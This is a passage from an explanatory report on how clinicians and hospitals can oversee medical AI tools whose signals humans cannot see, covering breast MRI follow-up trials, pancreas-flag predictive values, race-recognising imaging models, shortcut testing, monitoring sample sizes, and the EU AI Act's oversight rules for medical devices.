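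The MRI group's rate seems to leave out cancers that the trial's MRI scans found. About a quarter of those measured 17 mm or more, which would be around nine women, not three. This makes the comparison somewhat too favourable to MRI. But interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, most of the total difference of 21.3.

MRI found about 54 cancers for every 1,000 women assigned to it, far more than the 21 failures it prevented. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next mammogram while still small, and some might never have caused harm. Earlier detection also does not always lead to fewer advanced cancers. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study of high-risk women in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. Gudmundsson reports that the Swedish researchers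 need longer follow-up to learn whether MRI saves lives, and that the tool is not approved for clinical use.

### How MRI can check a flag that nobody understands

An MRI scan can check a flag from a mammogram because it measures something different. A mammogram records how much the tissue absorbs X-rays, and dense tissue can hide a tumour that absorbs about the same amount. In a breast MRI, a contrast agent leaks quickly out of the abnormal blood vessels that many tumours grow, so these tumours appear bright even if dense tissue hid them on the mammogram.

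Each later step also produces something a clinician can see. A radiologist sees a bright spot on the MRI, finds it again with ultrasound and takes a sample with a needle. A pathologist then examines the cells under a microscope. Neither needs to know what the AI responded to, and the diagnosis is as reliable as if the woman had found a lump herself.

The biopsy confirms that the woman has cancer, but not that the AI detected it. In 16 of the 36 cancers, the risk or masking score was higher than the score for signs of cancer. The AI may have flagged some of these women mainly because their mammograms were the kind on which radiologists miss tumours. Salim and colleagues also say that some of the mammograms showed subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they plan to ask radiologists to reread them. The trial is therefore much better evidence that MRI can check such flags than that every flag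 came from a signal radiologists cannot see.

A clear MRI was also good evidence, for about the next two years, that the mammogram had not missed a dangerous cancer. Of the women scanned, 83% had no finding that needed follow-up, and only about three women in the whole MRI group went on to have an early detection failure.

The number of scans needed to find each cancer was also manageable. Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. At 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, finding one cancer takes about 16 MRI scans, which would cost as much as about 155 mammograms. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about one cancer per 200 mammograms, so the cost per cancer is similar. At the detection rate in DENSE, finding each cancer would cost as much as about 600 mammograms.

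### How many pancreas flags would be right?

Suppose a hospital used REDMOD, the pancreas model, to check 1,000 high-risk people, 30 of whom will be diagnosed with pancreatic cancer within three years. With a sensitivity of 73%, it would flag about 22 of those 30. If its specificity were 88%, it would also flag about 116 of the other 970, so about 16% of its flags would be correct.

The 88% specificity is an assumption, close to the better of REDMOD's two results on outside scans. On the main test set, REDMOD's specificity was 81.1%. The table shows the effect of using that figure, and of testing the general population instead. The general-population figures use an assumed rate of one diagnosis per 1,000 people within three years, which is roughly the right scale for older adults.

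| Per 1,000 people tested | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, specificity 88% | 22 | 116 | 16% |
| High risk, specificity 81.1% | 22 | 183 | 11% |
| General population, specificity 88% | 0.7 | 120 | 0.6% |
| General population, specificity 81.1% | 0.7 | 189 | 0.4% |

In the general population, a hospital would have to follow up 165 to 260 people for each one who will develop the cancer. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* found the same problem with AI models that predict the disease from health records. Their positive predictive values were consistently below 1% when the disease was as rare as it is in the general population. The review distinguishes screening from risk enrichment, which means picking out a group whose risk is high enough to justify a test. A pancreas flag is more useful for risk enrichment, and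 only among people who already have another reason for concern.

Among high-risk people, the main obstacle is that doctors have no follow-up test that detects early pancreatic cancer as well as MRI detects breast cancer. False alarms are a smaller obstacle, since even the lower figure of 11% is better than in ScreenTrustMRI, where 6.4% of the flagged women who had an MRI had cancer.

### When the follow-up test finds nothing

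A doctor could follow up an AI flag on the pancreas with a detailed CT or MRI scan, or with endoscopic ultrasound, which images the pancreas from inside the stomach using a probe passed down the throat. But Mayo Clinic's *From challenge to change* reports that standard imaging misses up to 40% of small pancreatic cancers, even in high-risk people who are screened regularly.

If the follow-up test found 60% of the cancers among the 138 flagged people and raised no false alarms, it would detect about 13 of the 22 and miss nine. The 125 people with a clear result would include those nine, so each would still have a 7% chance of a cancer diagnosis within three years. That is less than the 16% before the test, but more than twice the 3% they started with.

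The real risk of cancer after a clear follow-up test could be higher. REDMOD flagged some scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, when the tumour may have been only a few millimetres across or may not have existed yet. If the follow-up test found only one in five of these future cancers, the risk after a clear result would be 13%.

A normal follow-up test therefore cannot show that a pancreas flag was false. It leaves the patient worried and the doctor with no target for a biopsy. A needle samples only a tiny part of the gland, so a normal sample taken without a target would mean little. Removing the whole pancreas would settle the question, but the operation is dangerous and always causes diabetes. At a 16% risk, five out of six of these patients would have had it unnecessarily.

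Repeating the scan can help only if someone looks for a new visible change, such as a mass or a widening duct. A second flag from REDMOD adds little, because its results rarely change between scans.

Waiting also has a drawback, which is that patients need more scans. In ScreenTrustMRI, women with an MRI finding that doctors could not biopsy were due for more scans after 6, 12 and 24 months. If a hospital followed the same schedule for pancreas flags, the 116 people with false alarms would have a total of 348 extra scans. CT scans would expose them to more radiation, while MRI scans would cost more and take longer.

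Biopsies can also do harm, even when they give a clear answer. In the Swedish trial, 35 of the 71 women who had one did not have cancer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 study of mammograms, cites evidence that false alarms in breast screening can cause distress and make women less likely to attend later screenings. It also notes that women who have had a false alarm have a higher long-term risk of breast cancer. False alarms may therefore discourage some of the women who most need to return. A warning about pancreatic cancer could well be more frightening.

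### Trials of follow-up after a flag

Mayo Clinic is testing REDMOD on new patients in a trial called AI-PACED. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* describes the participants as having newly developed diabetes and a score of at least 3 on ENDPAC, a risk score based on age and changes in weight and blood sugar. New diabetes can be an early effect of pancreatic cancer. Participants have a series of CT scans, which the AI analyses, and give blood samples for later research. The researchers want to know whether analysing the scans with AI finds cancer earlier than waiting for symptoms. According to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment*, they will also measure false alarms and clinical outcomes.

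Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists AI-PACED as a feasibility study with 100 participants and a start date of March 2026. If 3% of them develop the disease, three will have it, and REDMOD should flag about two. Three cases are far too few to measure sensitivity or to show that anyone lives longer. The trial could still give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. For example, if REDMOD flagged 18 of the 97 people without cancer, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 27%. The researchers would also learn how many people keep coming back for scans.

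A much larger trial, the Early Detection Initiative, is mainly designed to test CT screening itself and could show whether repeated scans help people at high risk. The trial's size is 12,500 participants, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI applied to prediagnostic CTs may help diagnose pancreatic cancer*. It also relies on ENDPAC. Its results matter for any pancreas AI, because finding people at risk does little good if the scans that follow don't change their outcomes.

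The University of California, San Francisco is running a trial of MRI in women with a high score from Mirai, the academic model of breast cancer risk. According to the US National Cancer Institute, the trial's main aim is to measure how many cancers MRI finds in women with a high Mirai score and a negative routine screening result. Women with a suspicious MRI finding may have a biopsy, and the researchers follow participants for two years.

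The trial will also compare women whose lifetime risk on the Tyrer-Cuzick model is 20% or more with women below that level. In the US, 20% is a common threshold for offering MRI, so many women in the lower group would not normally have one. If MRI finds many cancers among them, Mirai is adding information that doctors can act on. The researchers will compare interval cancers in the trial with those in past patients who had high Mirai scores but no MRI. This comparison is weaker than the random assignment in ScreenTrustMRI, because women who accept an extra scan may differ from those who were never offered one.

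MRI can also check only part of what Mirai predicts. It can find a tumour that is there now, but not one that will start growing in three years. So a woman's high five-year risk estimate may be sound even if her MRI is clear.

### Which outputs can anyone check?

Whether a second test can verify an output depends on what the output claims about the patient.

| When someone can check it | Example | What settles it |
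|---|---|---|
| Now | A weak heart flagged from an electrocardiogram | An echocardiogram |
| Now | A missed breast cancer suspected after a normal mammogram | MRI, then a biopsy of anything suspicious |
| Only with time | A pancreas flag followed by a clear scan | Whether cancer appears over the next few years |
| Never for one person | A five-year breast cancer risk of 3% | Nothing, though results from thousands of women can show whether such scores are accurate |

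Some outputs will take years to check. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* describes models that use CT scans to predict pancreatic cancer up to ten years ahead. A clinician who receives such a prediction might no longer be practising when the outcome is known.

Treatment can also make a prediction impossible to check. If a doctor removes a suspicious growth because of a prediction and no cancer appears, nobody can tell whether the removal prevented cancer or the prediction was wrong. Researchers can still estimate the treatment's effect by comparing randomly assigned groups, but they cannot tell whether it helped a particular patient.

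The same score can belong in different rows, depending on how a hospital uses it. If a high score leads to an MRI, the scan can usually show whether the woman has cancer now. If the hospital only tells her that her five-year risk is 3%, neither she nor her doctor can check the number, because it is compatible with either outcome. Linking a score to a good confirmatory test therefore makes the score more useful for oversight, even though the software is the same.

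### When the AI clears the patient

All of these checks begin only after the AI flags a patient. If the AI gives a patient a low score, nobody orders a second test, and a missed cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or another examination happens to reveal it.

This matters even for a tool as successful as AISmartDensity. Gudmundsson reports that just under 3 in 1,000 women in the low-risk group had an early detection failure. There were about 55,000 such women, so this amounts to around 160 failures. Without MRI, the 4,555 flagged women would have had about 119 failures at the rate in the trial's comparison group. More of the failures would therefore occur among women the AI had cleared. Offering MRI to all flagged women would prevent about a third of the total if every one of them had the same benefit as those in the trial, but fewer if, as in the trial, most women did not take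 up the invitation.

Other tools miss many of these cancers too. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a commercial product on old mammograms from Norway. The 3% of examinations it rated most suspicious included 19% of the interval cancers, while the 70% it rated least suspicious included 34.5%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a smaller study, found that 19 of 46 interval cancers (41%) had low AI scores. Radiologists who knew about the later cancers looked again at those 19 mammograms and found no sign of cancer in 12.

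Giving everyone a second test would be very inefficient. In the Norwegian data, the least suspicious 70% of examinations numbered about 712,000 and were followed by 625 interval cancers. Even if MRI found all of those cancers, it would take more than 1,100 scans to find each one.

Some patients have another test for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms from women who had had breast surgery or still had a marker clip from a biopsy. Radiologists had read 18 of the mammograms as normal before cancer was diagnosed, and the AI marked the right place on only three. Nine of the 18 cancers were found on MRI scans that the women were having because of their high risk. Another eight were found as lumps that could be felt, and one was found on a chest CT. If a hospital had cancelled the MRI scans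 of women with low AI scores, some of those nine cancers would probably have been found later.

Testing only flagged patients also distorts estimates of a tool's accuracy, a problem called verification bias. The hospital learns how many flags were false but not how many cancers the tool missed, so the tool's sensitivity can look much better than it is. One remedy is to give the confirmatory test to a random sample of unflagged patients, but the sample would have to be large because cancer is so rare among them. Following all patients for several years is slower but finds more of the missed cancers. Neither method helps a woman who finds a lump the month after a low AI score, and her doctor should investigate it as urgently as if she had never had the score.

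## Can testing the tool as a whole reveal hidden errors?

If nobody can check a tool's individual outputs, a hospital has to judge the tool by how it performs across many patients, as Alex London and others recommend. This works only if testing can expose the tool's errors, including those whose causes are as hard to see as the signal the tool detects.

### Models that recognise race

Radiologists have generally assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan and that race therefore plays no part in reading one. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They define race as a social rather than biological category.

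| Type of image | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the hospitals used in training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from other hospitals | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT from the training collection | 0.96 |
| Chest CT from other collections | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |

The chest X-ray models distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other models distinguished only Black and White patients. Results for X-rays of the neck and hand were around 0.9.

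The researchers then tested the obvious explanations. Race could be predicted with an AUC of only 0.55 from body mass index, 0.61 from breast density and age together, at most 0.61 from the patients' diagnoses, and 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body build combined. Bone density differs on average between racial groups, so the team dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide it, but the AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95. The models also predicted race from X-rays with no sign of disease, and from images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. However, when the team trained a model on data with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC was 0.75, so disease may account for some of the effect.

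The signal was not confined to one part of the image either. Blanking out any one of nine squares made almost no difference, and in most cases the models did nearly as well with a single square as with the whole X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Blurring lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. The models also performed well on images filtered to keep only fine detail, which the team's own radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

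Gichoya and colleagues did not measure how well radiologists could do the task, but Yang, Liu and colleagues later did, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). They showed 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging. The radiologists judged patients' sex fairly well but did barely better than guessing on race. They had no training for the task, and the retina experiment suggests that a lesson might have helped a little.

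A network can also learn information about race without being trained to. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, the researchers froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. Gichoya and colleagues warn that if a model used this information and made more errors for one race, radiologists "would not be able to tell". Radiologists can't see the signal in the image, and they often don't know the patient's race.

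### What the models respond to

Later research has found some technical clues to how models predict race. In a short review of this work, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a model can predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. It also names the patient's position as a major contributor. Staff usually take a chest X-ray from behind, but from the front if the patient is too ill to stand, so the view partly reflects how sick patients are and how the hospital treats them. *RadDiff* (2026) compares X-rays that a classifier confidently labelled as coming from White or Asian patients, and also attributes the predictions largely to non-biological differences.

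Sutariya and Petersen also tested a possible remedy, cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs before training networks to detect disease. At a second hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the networks' internal measurements fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while diagnostic performance stayed at about 0.74. At the first hospital, cropping made no difference. So some of the information about race probably lies outside the lungs, but cropping removes little of it.

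These findings are compatible with those of Gichoya and colleagues, who showed that no single clue they tested was enough. Many weak clues together might be enough, which would make the signal very hard to remove.

### Does it lead to worse diagnoses?

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found that chest X-ray models wrongly cleared patients from under-served groups more often than other patients (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021). The models' ability to recognise race may not explain this difference, because a model can contain information without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues explain that a network's final layer may give race no weight even if the earlier layers capture it (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023).

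Glocker and colleagues also note that the groups in these datasets differ in other ways. In a large Boston collection, 38% of X-rays from Black patients had no abnormal finding, compared with 29% of those from White patients, and the Black patients were younger. When the researchers resampled the test sets to even out these differences, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

Some evidence suggests that models do use demographic clues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of models with different settings and found that those containing more demographic information also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. For example, the correlation was 0.71 for race in models that detect fluid around the lungs. This is only a correlation, and the settings might have affected both the demographic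 information and the gaps.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive comparison, suggests that racial differences in false alarms come from the threshold. It tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no model ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. But when all patients shared one threshold, false alarm rates often differed between groups. The difference was significant in 107 models in Boston, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays in the worst-affected group, and in 54 models at Stanford, with a median of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so the models may have missed more disease in that group.

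The same pattern appeared when the researchers used a network whose image-processing layers had random weights. Unequal error rates can therefore arise in a network that hasn't learned to recognise race. On balance, the evidence for unequal errors is stronger than the evidence that race recognition causes them.

The warning from Gichoya and colleagues is right about individual outputs, because no radiologist could notice 12 extra false alarms per 100 by looking at one X-ray. But Lotfinia and colleagues found this difference by counting errors in thousands of patients whose race and diagnosis they knew.

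### How a test set can hide a shortcut

Developers usually set aside some of their scans at random and test the finished model on them. This shows whether the model has memorised its training scans, but any shortcut in the training scans will also work on the test scans.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. Neural networks could identify which of these two sites an X-ray came from almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that staff place at the edge of the picture.

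Suppose a model learned only to give every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every Maryland patient a low one. Its AUC would be 0.86 on a test set drawn from both places, which would make it look like a good pneumonia detector, but it would be useless at any third hospital. The actual model had also learned something about pneumonia itself. Its AUC was 0.93 on X-rays from the two training hospitals and 0.82 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

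A shortcut can also exist within one hospital. In 2019, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78. Networks could identify the scanner model perfectly from the images. Scanner type can predict fractures if, for instance, people who have fallen are scanned on the emergency department's machine and people with arthritis on the clinic's. The researchers then made a test set in which patients with and without fractures were similar in age, scanner and other factors. On this set the AUC was 0.52, no better than guessing.

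Sometimes a model's shortcut is a visible sign of treatment. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, lists models that recognised a collapsed lung by the drain doctors had already inserted to treat it. Almost any label can have a shortcut. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, Hill and colleagues trained a network that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans.

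When a disease is visible on scans, a radiologist can catch some of these errors, for example by seeing that there is no fracture where the model reports one. But when the model's correct flags also fall on normal-looking scans, the radiologist can't catch the errors this way, because a scan that looks normal may still have been flagged correctly.

### Testing at other hospitals

External validation means running the model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It is the most direct test for shortcuts that exist only in the training hospitals' data, and it exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia model. More generally, it can reveal dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

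External validation misses shortcuts that work in every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a model that recognises drains could pass external validation but would fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The models that predict race kept AUCs above 0.9 on chest X-rays from outside hospitals, which shows that a signal can carry over to new hospitals without being a sign of disease.

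Good results at other hospitals also don't guarantee that errors will fall equally on different groups of patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models that were more accurate at the training hospital were consistently more accurate at others, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models with the smallest gaps between patient groups at the training hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. So a hospital can't assume that a developer's fairness results apply to its own patients.

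### Comparing groups of patients

A subgroup audit measures a model's errors separately for different groups, such as men and women, or for each make of scanner. It can reveal a serious fault that does not show in the overall figures. Suppose sensitivity is 40% for one patient in ten and 80% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity would be 76%, which few people would find alarming.

Small groups make such audits difficult. Some difference between the best and worst groups will always appear by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that if performance were equally good in all four racial groups in Boston, the highest and lowest AUCs would still typically differ by about 0.05. A real difference of less than about 0.08 could easily go undetected, even though the test set held more than 11,000 patients.

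An audit can also lead people to the wrong cause of an error. In one combined dataset, a model gave false alarms for a collapsed lung on 34% of X-rays from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients came from Boston and about three-quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so some of the gap may be due to differences between hospitals.

The biggest limitation of these audits is that someone has to choose which groups to compare. Hospitals can compare a model's performance across ages and scanners because they record both. If the model fails on patients with an unrecorded feature, such as an unusual texture of the pancreas that nobody has described, no audit will separate those patients from the rest.

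### Altering the images

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by changing the scans, most simply by covering the organ that should matter. If a model can still detect lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-ray models from experiments like this.

The same study shows how the method can fail. In models for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, that use photographs of the eye, performance on masked images gave no sign of a shortcut. The study concludes that a model can look at the correct region but use the wrong feature. REDMOD is an obvious candidate for this problem, because it takes all its measurements inside the pancreas. Covering the rest of the abdomen would change little, even if REDMOD relied on a scanner's characteristic noise, because that noise is present in the pancreas too.

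*RoentMod* instead adds synthetic signs of disease to a chest X-ray without changing the rest of the image. If adding an enlarged heart raises a model's score for pneumonia, the model is confusing the two. Researchers have to know what a disease looks like to draw it, so they couldn't use this method to test a model for an imperceptible signal. They could still test suspected shortcuts, for example by adding one scanner's noise to another scanner's images.

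*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* presents a related method that changes the model instead. The method varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute such as age, and checks whether the model's errors become more or less fair. The result is better evidence that the model uses the attribute than showing that the model encodes it. But the method requires retraining the model, which a hospital normally can't do with a commercial product.

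### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on its new patients' scans but hides the outputs from clinicians. The scans come from the hospital's own machines and are prepared by its own staff, and the tool's errors cannot affect anyone's care.

Silent trials can find faults that tests on stored scans miss. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes one by Kwong and colleagues, whose model used ultrasound to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50, no better than chance, in the first silent run. The team found that the infants' ages, the share with a blockage on each side and the format of the images had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC was 0.85 in one silent run and 0.91 in another.

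Smaller faults may also matter. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five UK screening services. The software did well and showed no systematic differences between demographic groups. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. The data had shifted enough that the software needed a new threshold.

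A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to the tool, and it is often too short to include many patients from small groups. When the signal is imperceptible, a more basic weakness is that the trial can't quickly confirm the tool's findings. If the tool flags a scan that radiologists consider normal, nobody orders a confirmatory test because nobody sees the flag, so the hospital learns whether the flag was correct only if the disease appears later. A silent trial of REDMOD could show within weeks that the tool was flagging twice as many people as expected, but it would need up to three years to show whether those flags were correct.

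Silent trials also vary widely in design. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites the finding that no formal guidance exists for running them in healthcare.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a decline

After the tool enters use, a hospital can go on comparing its outputs with patients' diagnoses. Suppose a breast screening tool has a sensitivity of 80%, and a software update lowers it to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of confirmed cancers it needs is:

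n = (1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 109

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The tool should flag about 87 of 109 women with cancer. The hospital would investigate if the tool flagged 80 or fewer.

In the AI group of the Swedish trial, eight in every 1,000 women had a cancer that was found by the end of follow-up. At that rate, a hospital would need to screen about 13,600 women to include 109 with cancer. If it screens 10,000 a year, that would take about 16 months. The interval cancers would take about two more years to appear, so the hospital would discover the fault more than three years after the update.

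| What the hospital is trying to detect | Cancers needed | Time to screen enough women |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from a known 80% to 70% | 109 | 1.4 years |
| The same fall, with the earlier sensitivity measured at the same hospital | 231 before and 231 after | 2.9 years for each period |
| A fall from 80% to 76%, because sensitivity drops to 40% in one-tenth of women | 647 | 8.1 years |

In the last case, a subgroup audit would be much faster. The affected group would have about eight cancers a year, which is roughly enough to notice a fall from 80% to 40%. But the hospital would have to look at that particular group. If it checked 20 groups separately, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing was wrong.

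Larger services can find enough cancers sooner. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent trial in South Birmingham during which human readers recalled 416 women and 78 turned out to have cancer. At that rate, the service would find 109 cancers in about 11 months. Testing a pancreas tool would take longer. If 3% of the people tested develop the disease within three years, the hospital would have to test about 3,600 high-risk people and follow them all for three years to reach the same number.

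Monitoring the share of patients flagged, as Vara does, can reveal some faults sooner, but it is almost useless for detecting a fall in sensitivity. With eight cancers per 1,000 women, a fall from 80% to 70% would remove fewer than one flag per 1,000 women if false alarms stayed as common as before. That change is far too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### The cancers nobody counts

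These calculations assume that the hospital learns about every cancer. If it doesn't, verification bias can hide a serious fault. Suppose 80 women screened in a year have cancer. Clinicians find 60 of the cancers at screening, including 54 that the tool flagged. The other 20 appear later. The tool had flagged six of them, but the clinicians dismissed those flags. A hospital that counts only the cancers found at screening would calculate a sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 75%.

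Now suppose an update makes the tool miss all 20 of the later cancers. The hospital would still calculate 90%, even though it may have bought the tool to detect cancers that readers can't see and the tool would no longer do so.

Longer follow-up gives a much lower but more accurate estimate of sensitivity. The UK study of Google's software counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after screening, and found a sensitivity of 54% for the software and 44% for the first human reader. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) used mammograms from 2017 and also included cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round two years later. Such results can be thorough, but by the time they are published, the hospital may be using a different version of the software.

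### From a good record to one patient

If a tool has a good record, clinicians can reasonably treat its output as a probability. If 6% of the women it has flagged at a hospital turned out to have cancer, 6% is a reasonable first estimate for the next woman it flags, as long as the patients, equipment and software have stayed much the same. Separate results for her age group or the type of scanner used can improve the estimate if they include enough cancers.

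A shortcut can make even an accurate probability misleading. Suppose the pneumonia model had learned only to recognise the hospital. It would flag everyone at Mount Sinai, and 34% of those flags would be correct, matching its record there, but a flag would give doctors no new information. A doctor who already knew how common pneumonia was there and became more worried because of a flag would be counting the same fact twice. To rule this out, the hospital needs to know that the tool can separate sick from healthy patients who are alike in scanner, ward and other known clues. Badgeley and colleagues tested this with hip fractures.

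How much a clinician needs to trust the tool depends on what they will do with its result. A 6% chance of cancer can justify an MRI, and the MRI may still be worthwhile if an undetected fault means the true chance is 4%. The same track record could not justify an operation. It is also weaker evidence for trusting a low score, because hospitals count missed cancers later and less completely than other errors.

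## What the law requires of hospitals that use these tools

Hardly any law requires a hospital to check whether each AI output is correct before a clinician acts on it. Most rules in Europe and the United States require hospitals to appoint competent people, give them the power to overrule or stop the tool, and monitor its performance. Hospitals can do these things even when clinicians cannot see the signal the tool relies on. The most detailed of these rules, in the European Union's AI Act, do not yet apply to medical devices, and a proposal now before the European Parliament could remove them before they do.

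### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that this rule covers the vast majority of such devices, including diagnostic imaging software.

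The manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the tool so that people can oversee it. The hospital, or deployer, must put suitable people in charge of it. The table lists the main duties from the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Manufacturer | Enable overseers to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions |
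| 14(4)(b) | Manufacturer | Enable them to stay aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | Manufacturer | Enable them to interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | Manufacturer | Enable them to disregard, override or reverse any output |
| 14(4)(e) | Manufacturer | Enable them to stop the tool safely |
| 26(1) | Hospital | Follow the instructions for use |
| 26(2) | Hospital | Give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support |
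| 26(4) | Hospital | Make sure that any input data it controls suit the tool's purpose |
| 26(5) | Hospital | Monitor the tool, suspend it if it appears dangerous and report serious incidents |
| 26(6) | Hospital | Keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months |

A radiologist could have all five abilities listed in Article 14 and still be unable to verify any of an AI tool's outputs. For example, a radiologist overseeing REDMOD, the pancreas model, could know its sensitivity, understand that most of its flags are false, guard against trusting it too much, and have the authority to ignore a flag or switch the software off, but still be unable to tell whether the flag on a particular patient's scan was correct.

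Article 14 requires verification in one case, when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though there are exceptions for the police and border control. Legislators did not write the same rule for medical devices, which is good evidence that the rest of the article requires less.

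A hospital could still have a legal duty to check every output if the manufacturer's instructions for use say that a radiologist must confirm each finding before anyone acts on it, because Article 26(1) makes that step compulsory. This is reasonable for a lung nodule, but if the tool flags a pancreas that looks normal, staff could only record a confirmation without being able to verify the finding. Hospitals therefore have good reason to read this part of the instructions before they buy a tool.

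The Act requires hospitals to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a missed fracture, but a hospital must wait up to three years to judge many of REDMOD's flags and five years to judge a five-year risk score. There is therefore a strong argument that the Act requires hospitals to keep logs for much longer when a tool detects imperceptible signals.

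Hospitals don't necessarily have to tell patients about the tool. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people about systems that make or assist decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III does not include software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### A later start date, and a possible exemption

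These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Tools already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Vara's software for clearing mammograms on its own, which received its European certificate in September 2026, could therefore stay outside these rules for years. But manufacturers and users of exempt systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many European hospitals are public, but the amendments don't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

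The Omnibus also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, remove some duties where the medical device rules already give equal protection. The Commission can use this power to reduce manufacturers' duties under Article 14 but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

A second proposal would go much further. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposed revising the device rules. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that the revision would move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

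Parliament had asked for the same move during the negotiations on the Omnibus, but the final deal left it out. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, called this "not the outcome MedTech Europe sought". The proposed revision of the device rules is still pending. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. If the vote passed, Parliament would still have to agree a text with the member states.

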